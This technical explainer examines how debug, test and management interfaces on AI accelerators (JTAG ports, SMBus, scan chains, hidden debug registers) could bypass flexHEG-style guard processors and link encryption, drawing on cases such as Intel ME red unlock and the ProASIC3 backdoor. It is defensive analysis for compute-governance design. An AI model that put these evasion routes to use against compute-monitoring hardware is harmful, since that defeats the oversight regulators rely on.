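# Debug, test and management interfaces that bypass the encrypted data links of AI accelerators

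## The guard processor, the encrypted links and the other ways into an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning. Most accelerators in use come from NVIDIA, whose data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) include the H100 and the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies can make them, so some researchers who want enforceable rules on AI development have looked for ways to build compliance checks into the hardware.

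A guard processor is a separate security chip through which an accelerator's data links must pass. These are PCIe, which connects the accelerator to its host computer and to network cards, and NVLink, NVIDIA's faster connection between accelerators. The devices at the two ends of an encrypted link encrypt and authenticate the traffic, so someone tapping the wires cannot read the data or alter it unnoticed.

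A side interface is any electrical connection into an accelerator other than PCIe and NVLink. Engineers use side interfaces to test the chip at the factory, find faults, set voltages, read temperatures and replace firmware, the low-level code that runs on small control processors inside the chip. Traffic on these interfaces does not pass through a guard on the data links unless the designers route it there, so the guard's security guarantees depend partly on what the side interfaces can do.

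### The flexHEG design

The best-developed guard design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew out of an idea by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), says there should be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", including physical tampering, that leaves the accelerator working. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) provides the engineering detail and describes a design with two main parts.

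The guard, also called a guarantee processor, collects information about what the accelerator is computing, compares it with agreed rules and signs a certificate stating the result. The owner can show the certificate to a regulator or a treaty partner without handing over the model. The guard accepts new firmware only when enough parties on an agreed list have signed it, so no single party can rewrite the rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the guard and the accelerator, and it can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show an inspector that someone opened it. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, and wipes secret keys or destroys the accelerator if the sensors detect tampering.

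For stronger guarantees, the guard works through an "interlock", a component on the accelerator's main data path that Petrie and Aarne describe as "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator". The guard can therefore monitor or block the whole flow, and nobody has to trust or understand the accelerator's internals.

The proposed method for counting training computation relies on data entering and leaving each accelerator only through its guard. At the start, a power cycle clears each accelerator's memory, and its guard opens a log with a count of zero. Before sending data to another accelerator, the guard sends its log. The receiving guard adds any sources missing from its own log and, for sources already there, keeps the higher count. Listing the sources separately prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a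 second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running tally would reach 5,000. Data from outside the cluster needs an auditor's explanation or has to wait, perhaps for months, so that a developer cannot stop at the permitted limit and restart from half-trained weights with a count of zero.

This works only if everything in the accelerator's memory passed through the interlock. If someone wrote weights into memory through another port, those weights would have no log, and the count would omit their history.

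The only-path claim is therefore a condition that a design has to meet, not a finding about any existing chip. The paper's preferred retrofit shows how demanding that condition is. It would put the guard in the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects accelerators to the wider data-centre network. In the paper's main example, NVIDIA's 72-accelerator NVL72 rack, NVLink runs to its own switches and bypasses that card. A separate front-end network handles the internet and stored data, and a separate management network reaches the equipment. A guard in the NIC covers only one of these routes. For the claim to hold, the enclosure would have to contain the NVLink wiring, and the remaining routes would have to end at the guard or be closed.

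Petrie and Aarne discuss the management module only as a possible location for the guard. Its drawback, in their view, is that it sits off the main data path, where an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Their appendix on threats lists six kinds of attack, including firmware bugs, physical tampering and backdoors planted during manufacture, but it does not list debug ports, test circuits or management buses. The interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, requires that the guard contain no exploitable "debugging logic", but does not require the same of the accelerator. It does raise a related problem, which is that someone could divert bare accelerator chips before they are installed with a guard, unless the manufacturer pairs each chip cryptographically with one guard and the chip cannot run without it. That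 pairing would be a setting inside the accelerator, so an attacker could also target it through a side interface.

How much of this the enclosure solves depends on where its wall runs. Petrie and Aarne consider walls around a chip, a board, a tray, a rack and a whole data centre. The overview by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, puts the accelerator's memory and other components inside the enclosure with it. Test pins behind a sealed wall are out of reach until someone breaks in. Wires that cross the wall can still be reached from outside, and some have to cross it because the boards need power and operators with thousands of them want temperatures and fault reports. Petrie and Aarne also ask that the system not get in the way of debugging and that it allow for maintenance, both of which are harder if everything is sealed. They think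 that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

### The parts of an accelerator board

Accelerators differ in layout but share the same main parts. The die, at the centre, is the piece of silicon that does the computing. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it in the same package and hold model weights and working data.

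The die also contains the control processors that run the firmware. Petrie and Aarne cite a figure of 10 to 40 of these cores per NVIDIA GPU. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the host and has access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. Whoever decides what runs on those cores effectively controls the whole accelerator. Fuses on the die store keys, identities and permanent settings in one-time-programmable bits. In test mode, scan chains join the chip's storage elements into a long shift register so that a tester can set and read their contents.

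Around the package sit the supporting parts:

- a firmware memory, usually a flash chip, with the code that the control processors load at power-up;
- voltage regulators, which turn the board's supply into the low voltages that the die needs;
- pins or pads for JTAG, a standard serial port for testing and debugging chips;
- SMBus and I2C, slow two-wire buses for monitoring and configuring the chips on a board;
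- a management controller, a small computer that supervises the machine independently of its main processor.

A server's management controller is called the BMC, and a baseboard carrying several GPUs may have its own, called the HMC. Commands are out-of-band when they go through a management controller and its buses instead of the host's PCIe connection. PCIe and NVLink leave the board through separate connectors, and most discussion of encryption starts with those connectors.

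### Where link encryption ends

The H100's confidential mode encrypts transfers and blocks the host from protected memory. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's white paper on this mode, describes how data moves between the host and the GPU. A virtual machine on the host first agrees on a secret key with the GPU through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties settle on a key over a line that others can overhear. The virtual machine encrypts its data with AES-GCM, a cipher that also produces a tag for detecting any alteration. It puts the result in a "bounce buffer", which is ordinary host memory that other software on the machine can read. The GPU copies the encrypted data in, decrypts it and computes. Results return the same way. Both ends also advance a counter with every message, so replaying a recorded message fails. NVIDIA's later white paper,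 on Hopper and Blackwell, adds a direct route on which the hardware encrypts PCIe traffic as it passes.

On either route, the protection stops where the data enters the chip. The arithmetic units work on plaintext, so the chip's internals hold plaintext.

Computing overhead is one reason to stop there. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that encryption would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for all PCIe traffic, 3% for NVLink and 11% for HBM. Even if HBM were encrypted, the registers and caches would still hold unencrypted data.

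A flexHEG link would end in much the same place, at an encryption engine under the guard's control, and the enclosure would protect the connection from there to the accelerator. To form a cluster, each guard generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved recipients and sends it to them. Petrie and Aarne chose one key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators at once. They acknowledge that this lets an attacker who compromises one node get the keys of every sender that node was receiving from, and read or forge those senders' traffic.

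Anyone using an interface that reaches the chip's internals can bypass the link encryption without breaking AES-GCM, because the chip has already decrypted the data.

Which links are encrypted also depends on the product and mode. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for systems of eight H100 or H200 GPUs, leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. On the later HGX B200 and B300, NVIDIA offers NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, as encrypting every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink fabric. Encrypting these links helps protect against cable tapping, but it doesn't change what someone can read inside a chip through a debug port.

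### Three questions for each interface

How much a side interface matters comes down to three questions.

- Can it load code? That means getting the accelerator, or one of its control processors, to run instructions that did not come past the guard.
- Can it read out data? Weights and working data count, and so do keys.
- Can it disable protections? Examples are switching off the check on firmware signatures, lowering an internal firewall or reopening a debug function that the manufacturer had closed.

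An attacker who gains one kind of access can often use it to gain another. For example, a setting that turns off signature checks lets unauthorised firmware run, and firmware on a core with access to the memory controllers can read HBM. Each finding also depends on the mode the chip is in, whether the attacker has to open the enclosure, and which chip the evidence comes from. An experiment on a microcontroller shows that a kind of attack can work on silicon, but not whether an H100 would resist it.

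The three also differ in how many machines an attacker must compromise. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing sensitive data may take only one compromised device, while evading a licensing rule could require modifying thousands or millions. A method that takes a week of laboratory work per board is therefore a serious threat to model weights but a poor way to evade a limit on computation.

### The tenant's adversary and the guard's adversary

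Accelerators already ship with protections on some side interfaces, but NVIDIA built them for a different threat model, so they should not be credited to the guard processor.

Confidential computing protects a tenant, the customer who rents a machine, from the host who runs it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, describes the technology as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. The goals Nertney gives for the H100 fit that description. The host should be unable to read or alter the tenant's code and data, and anyone who clips a device onto the PCIe bus should learn nothing. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope. Before sending anything, the tenant asks for attestation, a report of the chip's identity, firmware and security settings, signed by the chip. If the settings are wrong, the tenant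 does not send its data.

With a guard, the adversary is the chip's owner, who is both tenant and host, so no outsider has data to withhold. The owner runs the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines and sets confidential mode. According to Nertney, none of the mode's encryption paths or special firewalls are active when it is off. NVIDIA states that the H100 disables JTAG in confidential mode, but the owner controls whether that mode is on. A guard could refuse to pass data until the accelerator attests that the mode is on. The guarantee would then depend on the attestation key staying secret and the mode staying on afterwards.

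The definition of a successful attack also changes. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) says the owner should be able to rely on the hardware for confidentiality and integrity, while the governing authority should be able to rely on it for control over availability, meaning whether a given computation can run at all. That control should hold whatever the owner tries, even with secret help from foreign governments. A physical attack should leave the chip inoperable. Confidential computing doesn't require this, because a tenant loses no secrets when a host shuts the machine down or runs a different job.

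An owner also has years to attack the hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that an old generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. The owner has the boards throughout, can buy spares to practise on and can accept ruining some. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state that openly abandons a treaty might put thousands of specialists on the problem. A state that is still pretending to comply has to worry about inspections and whistleblowers, but may have helped design or manufacture the hardware.

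Outsiders can check only part of what the vendor promises. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the system together from scattered disclosures. The GPU's kernel module was the only open-source component, and the paper offers reasoned speculation about the parts its experiments couldn't reach. A tenant who has decided to trust NVIDIA more than the cloud company can accept this limit, but a government checking a rival's compliance, or having its own checked, may not trust NVIDIA at all.

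Some of the vendor's protections against the host also work against the accelerator's owner. The H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so neither the host nor the owner can run their own firmware on it as long as the signature check works. But each such protection needs to be reassessed with the owner as the attacker.

### Guard designs in 2026

Newer work on guards is more explicit about boundaries but mostly doesn't address these interfaces. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms and compared the enclosed guard with two alternatives. One spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the die, and the other reuses the performance counters that accelerators already have. Ansari finds the guard easier to harden than the scattered blocks, but notes that it is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much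 passing all of a chip's input and output through it slows the chip. Ansari does not list a port that bypasses the guard as a weakness, but raises a related concern about the counters, which were designed for debugging and are exposed through firmware interfaces. Ansari also places on-chip metering, including the guard, among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use and does not sit on the data path.

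*WADJET* (November 2026) explicitly states the only-path condition. It covers accelerators on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures, so it is evidence about a different kind of device. A gate authorises each job before the accelerator runs it, and this gate must be the only bus path from the processor to the accelerator's registers. That condition is much more precise than "the only path for data", but also narrower. The adversary is the accelerator's own operating software. *WADJET* excludes physical attacks and fault injection, so its guarantee does not cover an owner with a probe on the board.

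The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has published designs that move the boundary outwards, so that the accelerators need not be trusted. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes guarding the communication links in and out of the hardware, with help from cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the cost of the cluster. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses network taps as its default source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) takes a similar approach, and lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among the alternatives. In such designs the management network matters more, because it may well run outside the building, while a JTAG port deep inside matters less, because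 anything that comes out of it still has to leave the building.

The flexHEG reports remain the fullest account of a guard on the accelerator itself, but they do not yet specify what should happen to the accelerator's JTAG port, scan chains and SMBus.

### How much a slow interface can carry

Side interfaces are slow, and a rough calculation can show how much protection that gives. The example here is a board with 80 GB of HBM, the capacity of a common H100 version. The assumptions are that SMBus runs at 100 kHz and spends nine clock cycles on each byte (eight for the data and one for the acknowledgement), that a JTAG port runs at 50 MHz and moves one bit per cycle, and that PCIe carries 64 GB/s in one direction. The calculation leaves out protocol overhead, which would slow the attacker further on every interface.

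Sending 80 billion bytes over SMBus, at nine cycles per byte, takes 720 billion cycles, or 7.2 million seconds. The table gives the same calculation for the other links and for two smaller targets: a 1 MB piece of firmware (a size chosen for illustration) and a 32-byte key (the length that 256-bit AES uses).

| Interface | 32-byte key | 1 MB of firmware | 80 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMBus, 100 kHz | about 3 milliseconds | 90 seconds | about 83 days |
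| JTAG, 50 MHz | about 5 microseconds | 0.16 seconds | about 3.6 hours |
| PCIe, 64 GB/s | under a nanosecond | about 16 microseconds | 1.25 seconds |

These are the shortest possible times, and they assume that the interface can reach the target, which is usually harder to establish than the times themselves.

An 83-day copying time is weak protection against an owner. If 1,000 boards hold copies of the same weights, the owner needs to copy only 80 MB from each, which takes two hours. The 3.6 hours needed over JTAG is also short compared with the three-month wait that Petrie and Aarne suggest, as an example, for data re-entering a cluster. A training run is better protected, because its weights change many times during a slow copy.

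A low speed makes bulk data harder, and sometimes infeasible, to steal, but it does not protect keys or control bits. An attacker can copy a session key over the slowest bus in the table in three milliseconds, then use it to decrypt the traffic it protected, if that traffic was recorded from the fast link. Sending one byte over SMBus takes 90 microseconds, and if that byte disables a firewall or opens a debug port, the attacker can copy the 80 GB over a faster route.

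## JTAG ports and on-chip debug access

A JTAG port can be nearly harmless or give its user complete control of a chip, depending on what the designers connected to it. It is named after the Joint Test Action Group, an industry committee that wanted a standard way for factories to check the connections on circuit boards. Chip designers later used the same few wires to debug processors.

### How the port works

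A JTAG port has a clock wire, a wire for data going in, a wire for data coming out and a wire that steers the port's control logic. Some chips add a reset wire. The control logic, called the test access port or TAP, manages one instruction register and several data registers in a fixed sequence:

1. The tester sends an instruction into the instruction register, one bit per clock cycle.
2. The instruction selects a data register and connects it between the data-in and data-out wires.
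3. The TAP copies a value from the chip into that register.
4. The tester shifts the value out while shifting a new one in.
5. The TAP applies the new value to whatever part of the chip the register controls.

The data registers on a chip, and what they control, therefore determine what a JTAG user can do. Two very common registers, IDCODE and BYPASS, are harmless. IDCODE identifies the manufacturer and the part. BYPASS is a single bit with no effect. Engineers often wire several chips in a chain, each passing its output to the next, and testers use BYPASS for the chips they aren't testing. One connector can serve a whole board this way, so the connector that reaches an accelerator may sit next to a different chip.

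The debug specification for RISC-V, an open processor standard, lists three uses for JTAG in its chapter *6.1. Debug Transport Module (DTM) (non-ISA extension)*: testing the connections between chips (boundary scan), testing a chip itself, and observing or changing what a chip does while it runs (debugging). Testing a chip itself often involves scan chains, which many designs make reachable through JTAG. Boundary scan and debugging differ greatly in what they expose.

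### What boundary scan can reach

JTAG began as a way to sample a chip's pins without a physical probe, as the hardware-security blogger wrongbaud explains. Designers place a storage cell between each pin and the chip's internal logic and link the cells into one long data register. One instruction samples the pins while the chip runs normally. Another cuts the pins off from the internal logic and lets the tester drive them. If the tester sets a pin on one chip and the change does not reach the neighbouring chip, the connection between them is broken.

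Boundary scan alone can't load code into an accelerator. A tester may be able to rewrite the board's firmware memory by driving the pins that lead to it, but the accelerator will still check the new firmware's signature at startup. Boundary scan also can't change internal settings, except any that the chip reads from its pins at power-up.

Boundary scan can read very little data. Pins on an encrypted link show only ciphertext. The connections to HBM carry plaintext if the chip does not encrypt its memory, but boundary scan is far too slow to follow them. If the register has 10,000 cells and the clock runs at 50 MHz, the speed assumed in the earlier table, each snapshot takes 10,000 cycles and the tester gets 5,000 a second. Each data connection to an H100's memory carries about 5 billion bits a second, so the tester would catch about one bit in a million, which isn't enough to reconstruct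 a set of weights.

### What a debug port can reach

A debug port uses the same wires, but one of its data registers connects to the chip's processors or its internal bus. Google's *Debugging on Coral NPU* describes a typical arrangement. The Coral NPU is a small AI processor for edge devices, not one of Google's data-centre TPUs, and its debug hardware follows the RISC-V standard. The debug module can halt the core, run it one instruction at a time, and read or write its registers and memory.

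The JTAG user controls that block through a data register with fields for an address, a value and an operation. To read, the user shifts in an address and a read command, then shifts again to collect the result. In the RISC-V design, each exchange moves 32 bits of data, with 9 bits of overhead if the address is 7 bits long and a few more clock cycles for the TAP. With this overhead, copying 80 GB over JTAG would take at least about five hours, up from the 3.6 hours in the earlier table.

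Some chips allow debug access without involving the processor. Lattice Semiconductor's *Joint Test Action Group (JTAG) Bridge IP Core* is a ready-made circuit that turns JTAG signals into reads and writes on AXI, a widely used on-chip bus. The user can reach memory and control registers directly while the processor does other work.

**Loading code.** A debug port that can write to memory and control a processor can make it run new code. Signature checks often don't prevent this, because they normally happen when the chip starts and the debugger writes to memory afterwards. For example, in Texas Instruments' *F29H85x-SDK 1.03.00.00*, a development kit for a family of microcontrollers, a small program loaded over JTAG needs no signature and bypasses the boot check. The permanent firmware that this program installs does need valid signatures, and Texas Instruments warns that the method may not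 work on chips in their most secure state.

A JTAG port can read anything that the bus lets it address, and it reads plaintext because link encryption ends before the data gets there. JTAG can even serve as the main data connection. In an example design from Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2025), a neural network runs on an FPGA and the host communicates with it over JTAG. Weights, inputs, outputs and intermediate results all sit in the board's memory. None of that traffic would pass through a guard on PCIe. The designers chose this arrangement on a reconfigurable chip, so it doesn't show what an H100's JTAG port can reach.

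A debugger can disable a chip's internal firewalls if it can write to the registers that configure them, which are often on the same bus as everything else. Designers can prevent this by making the bus treat the debugger as an untrusted device that can access only a few harmless addresses. A JTAG connector on a board therefore isn't enough to answer any of the three questions.

Closing the JTAG pins may not block access to the debug module. The RISC-V specification allows several routes to the module and recommends that, ideally, every component that communicates with the outside world, including USB, should offer one. It also recommends that a system reset leave the debug logic running, so that engineers can keep control of a processor through a restart. An inspector who resets such a chip to return it to a known state may therefore leave a debugger attached.

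### Tenstorrent's Blackhole

The clearest public example on an AI accelerator comes from Tenstorrent, which publishes much of its firmware. Its Blackhole chip has up to 140 compute cores and 32 GB of memory on the board. Two controllers manage the board. A cluster of processors inside the accelerator handles PCIe, memory, clock speeds and temperature limits, while a separate Arm microcontroller on the board handles power-on, fans and SMBus communication.

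The microcontroller has a JTAG connection to the accelerator and uses it in ordinary operation. Tenstorrent's *jtag.h* defines functions that read or write a 32-bit word on the accelerator's internal AXI bus, or write a whole block. Tenstorrent's *jtag_bitbang.c File Reference* shows that the firmware does this by switching the physical JTAG pins. Functions in Tenstorrent's *jtag_bootrom.c File Reference* patch the accelerator's boot code, verify the patch and reset the on-chip control processor. Engineers can also use firmware shell commands to read the chip's identity and set its JTAG registers, according to Tenstorrent's *jtag_shell.c File Reference*.

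On Blackhole, JTAG can load code and read whatever the internal bus exposes. It is less clear how much of the 32 GB it can read directly, because the functions take a 32-bit address, which covers only about 4.3 GB, and the published interface does not define which parts of the board's memory fall within that range. Code running on the control processor might be able to read more, because that processor manages the memory. None of the functions takes a password or a signature.

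As of firmware version 19.8, the microcontroller detects a missing or badly connected power cable and passes a power limit of zero to the accelerator over JTAG. When the control processor reads the zero, it stops the clocks of all the compute tiles but keeps PCIe working, according to Tenstorrent. A single value sent over JTAG can therefore shut down all the computing on the chip without touching the data links. This kind of connection could let a guard enforce a shutdown or an attacker undo one.

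None of this is a vulnerability. Tenstorrent advertises Blackhole's openness to owners and developers, and the design contradicts no published claim that the chip resists its owner. But the layout matters to anyone guarding the board, because an attacker who replaced the microcontroller's firmware would control the accelerator's JTAG port without attaching a probe. An enclosure around the board would keep people away from the JTAG pins, but it would still fail if SMBus wires crossed its wall and someone could use them to take over the microcontroller.

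### What NVIDIA has said about JTAG

NVIDIA's public position is a single sentence in the 2023 white paper on the H100, where Nertney writes that JTAG access is "disabled when the GPU is operating in Confidential Mode". That paper was an early-access release and includes a warning that the early software might not support all of the paper's claims. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, repeat the statement for both Blackwell and the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

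If the statement is accurate and "disabled" covers every JTAG function, the port can't load code, read data or disable protections while the mode is on. That is a useful assurance for a tenant, but an owner who wants to get around a guard has more options, several of which the statement doesn't address.

The most important question is what happens to JTAG access when confidential mode is off, because Nertney's description of that state does not mention JTAG. NVIDIA may well close the debug functions on every chip it sells by some other means, such as a fuse or a signed unlock credential, but the white papers don't mention this. Any restriction that confidential mode adds must be reversible, because the owner can switch the mode off, either from the host over PCIe or out-of-band through the BMC.

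Programmers who need to measure performance can also use a development mode, DevTools. Nertney writes that this mode keeps every confidential feature on except the data paths that the tools need. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of slides on the same system, describes the protections in DevTools mode as off, with the driver merely using the same paths. The accounts conflict, and neither establishes whether JTAG is open. A guard that relies on attestation should therefore reject DevTools mode along with the off mode.

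"Disabled" is also vague. It could mean that the pins are electrically dead, or that the TAP still responds to IDCODE and boundary scan but rejects debug instructions. If firmware closes the port, the port may be open for a period after power-up, unless the hardware keeps it closed until the firmware takes over. An owner can restart the machine as often as they like, so even a short period would matter.

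A change of mode takes effect only after a reset, and the chip blocks access to its memory until firmware has scrubbed it. The firmware also clears the registers and the on-chip memory. If the scrubbing works, an owner can't load weights in confidential mode, switch the mode off and read the weights over JTAG.

But scrubbing doesn't protect secrets that are meant to survive a reset. Each H100 has a private identity key in its fuses, and the signatures on its attestation reports trace back to that key. If JTAG could read the key with confidential mode off, the owner could later forge reports that the mode was on. No public evidence shows that JTAG can do this, and a careful designer would keep the key out of a debugger's reach in every mode, but the white papers don't discuss JTAG access to the key.

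Little public information is available about JTAG access on the H100. The open kernel module used in the experiments in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* runs on the host, so it can't be used to determine how the chip handles its JTAG pins. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later study of the same system, notes that NVIDIA's patents are more detailed than its white papers, but that their abstract legal wording covers many possible designs. Independent tests of the H100's JTAG port, with confidential computing on or off, do not appear to be public.

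### AMD, Google and Intel

There appears to be no equivalent public statement for NVIDIA's Rubin, AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's data-centre TPUs or Intel's Gaudi. Google's Coral documentation shows full debug access in one of the company's AI designs, but a small edge processor is poor evidence about a data-centre TPU. The lack of a public statement doesn't mean that the ports are open, because manufacturers often describe debug access only in documents that customers receive under a confidentiality agreement.

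AMD's security bulletins do describe debug access flaws in its other processors. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed a vulnerability, publicly recorded as CVE-2025-52533, in an on-chip debug interface of its EPYC server processors. An attacker who already had high privileges could switch the interface on and might then read or alter protected data. AMD rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. It had released a fix for the EPYC 7003 series in January 2025, but planned none for the older 7001 and 7002 series.

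AMD left those chips unfixed because it reasons that an attacker able to reach the debug interface would gain nothing more from it. Reaching it requires control of the operating system's kernel and administrator access to the BMC, and these older processors lack SEV-SNP, AMD's strongest protection for virtual machines against the host that runs them. This reasoning makes sense for a server owner worried about intruders, but an owner trying to get past a guard has both kinds of access from the start. If a vendor closes debug interfaces only where they would break a promise to customers, interfaces that threaten a guard may stay open, because no vendor has yet promised to protect a guard from the machine's owner.

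This evidence concerns CPUs, although EPYC processors often host accelerators. The same bulletin covers the Instinct MI300A, which combines CPU and accelerator parts in one package, but lists it only for a different flaw.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-0040* (2026) describes another AMD flaw, a weak barrier between the JTAG port and the internal AXI bus on several Ryzen processors for laptops, desktops and embedded systems. Someone with physical access could read or overwrite a set of debug registers. The record gives a score of 5.3 and lists no Instinct products. AMD fixed the flaw with new platform firmware, which suggests that the barrier on these chips depends at least partly on firmware configuring it correctly.

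### Debug registers that software can reach

Many chips expose some debug controls as registers that software with enough privilege can read and write without a probe. On an accelerator, this software would typically run on the host and access the registers over PCIe. The registers are therefore not strictly a side interface, but they can give access to the same circuits as a debug port.

NVIDIA disclosed two flaws of this type in a notice dated 19 November 2021, which Vulners' *Security Notice* (2021) reposts. Both were in a microcontroller inside the company's GPUs and Tegra mobile chips. *CVE-2021-1088 Detail* (2021), from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes debug mechanisms with too little access control. NVD's *CVE-2021-1105 Detail* describes a flaw that let a privileged user access debug registers while the chip was running. Both entries list information disclosure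 as the result, but they don't specify which information was exposed or mention loading code or disabling protections.

INCIBE's *CVE-2021-1088* (2021), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, includes data-centre machines among the affected products. It lists the DGX-1 with P100 or V100 accelerators, the DGX-2 and the DGX Station A100, which span the Pascal, Volta and Ampere generations. NVIDIA didn't announce the Hopper-based H100 until March 2022, so the entry doesn't show whether Hopper had the same flaws.

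INCIBE gives CVE-2021-1088 a severity of 4.4 out of 10, partly because an outside attacker would first have to obtain elevated privileges. The machine's owner already has them, so published severity scores can understate how much a debug flaw matters to a guard.

In December 2023 Boris Larin and colleagues at the security company Kaspersky published *Operation Triangulation: The last (hardware) mystery*, an analysis of spyware that had infected its employees' iPhones. The attackers had already broken into the operating system's kernel by other means, but Apple's chips have a further protection that stops even the kernel from changing certain areas of memory. The spyware bypassed this protection by writing to hardware registers that Apple had not documented and did not use in its own software. When the spyware supplied an address, some data and a matching check value, the chip wrote the data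 to that address despite the protection.

Kaspersky's researchers linked the registers to the chip's graphics coprocessor. They guessed that Apple's engineers or its factory had used the feature for testing or debugging, or that Apple had left it in by mistake. They could not explain how the attackers had learned to use it. Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-38606, in a July 2023 software update. According to Kaspersky, the update added the registers' addresses to a list of areas that software is not allowed to use.

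Apple's flaw means the answer to the third question is clearly yes for the phone chips involved, provided the attacker already controlled the kernel. Apple has tight control over its hardware and software, yet it shipped several generations of a chip with a powerful function that its own software did not use. The flaw does not show that any accelerator has similar registers.

Software-reachable registers are in one respect easier for a guard to handle than JTAG, because commands that arrive over PCIe have to pass the guard, which can block them if it can read the traffic. Deciding which commands to block is harder. Apple's list of forbidden addresses became useful only after someone had found the dangerous ones. A list of permitted addresses would be safer, but someone would have to compile it for each accelerator and driver version, probably with the manufacturer's help.

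### A hidden function on the ProASIC3

A manufacturer can also leave a function accessible through the JTAG port without customers knowing about it. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported such a case in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel designed and Microsemi sold after buying Actel. Microsemi promoted the chip as highly secure because customers could lock their designs inside it with encryption keys and a passkey.

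The researchers looked for JTAG commands missing from the public documentation and studied how the chip responded to them. They found extra functions protected by a secret key. To get the key, they measured tiny variations in the chip's electrical activity while it processed commands, a method called side-channel analysis. They used their own more sensitive version, which they called pipeline emission analysis.

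They reported that an attacker with the key could read out the customer's supposedly protected design, replace its keys, change low-level settings or permanently damage the chip. They also said the function was part of the silicon, so no update could remove it from chips already in use.

Microsemi replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the findings, because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment, but it denied having designed any feature to get around customers' security. It acknowledged an internal test facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but said that it disabled this facility on all shipped devices and that entering it required the customer's own passcode. Worried customers could choose a stricter setting that shut off passcode access completely.

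The word "backdoor" caused a separate argument. Early press coverage suggested Chinese sabotage, for which the paper had no evidence. The security researcher Robert Graham argued that it was most likely an ordinary debugging feature the manufacturer left in place. His explanation is probably the better one, but the distinction makes little difference to a guard, because a leftover debugging feature gives an attacker the same access as a deliberate backdoor.

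The ProASIC3 is older and much simpler than an accelerator, and it protected a circuit design rather than model weights, so we can infer little about an H100 from the measurements. But a lock that depends on a secret stored in an accelerator would have the same weakness, because an owner with a laboratory and plenty of spare chips can try to measure the secret. A chip that checks a digital signature on an unlock credential avoids this particular problem, because the private signing key never has to be on the chip.

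### Intel's Management Engine and a reopened port

Firmware running on a chip can sometimes reopen the chip's debug port. Intel's Management Engine is a small computer built into the company's chipsets and some of its processors. It runs its own signed firmware, independently of the main operating system, and has extensive access to the machine. Intel reserved its highest level of debug access, which researchers call "red unlock", for its own engineers.

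Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies got around this restriction. In *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer, or Running Unsigned Code in Intel Management Engine* (2017), they described a memory error in the engine's start-up firmware, which copied a configuration file from the board's flash memory without properly checking its size. By putting an oversized file there, they could run their own code on the engine while Intel's signature on the firmware remained valid. That code could turn on the restricted debug access, and they connected to the engine's JTAG through an ordinary USB port that Intel had also equipped for debugging.

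On the affected machines, the attack loaded code and opened a debug port that Intel had closed, which let the researchers read the engine's internals. The attacker mainly needed to be able to write to the relevant part of the board's flash memory. Someone with physical access to the board can often do this with a hardware programmer, and software can do it on some poorly configured machines.

Intel reviewed its firmware and, in November 2017, published an advisory and updates that fixed this error and several related ones. The researchers pointed out that someone able to write to the flash memory could reinstall the old, vulnerable firmware because it still carried a valid signature.

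In 2020 Ermolov and Goryachy, with Dmitry Sklyarov, used the opened port on a low-power Intel processor to extract the key that decrypts updates to the processor's microcode, the lowest layer of its instructions. Intel replied that this did not expose customers to a security risk, because Intel did not rely on keeping that information secret. The researchers could read microcode updates but could not issue their own to other people's machines, because the key for signing updates is not in the chip. Intel also said that computer makers who followed its manufacturing guidance had already closed the unlock functions that the work required.

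Modern accelerators share the features that made the Management Engine attack possible, although the Management Engine is not an accelerator and we can't infer anything about NVIDIA's firmware from the specific error. Accelerators contain many control processors running signed firmware, which reads data that an owner may be able to influence. If any of that firmware can change the chip's debug settings, one memory error in it could reopen JTAG, and stricter signature checks would not help.

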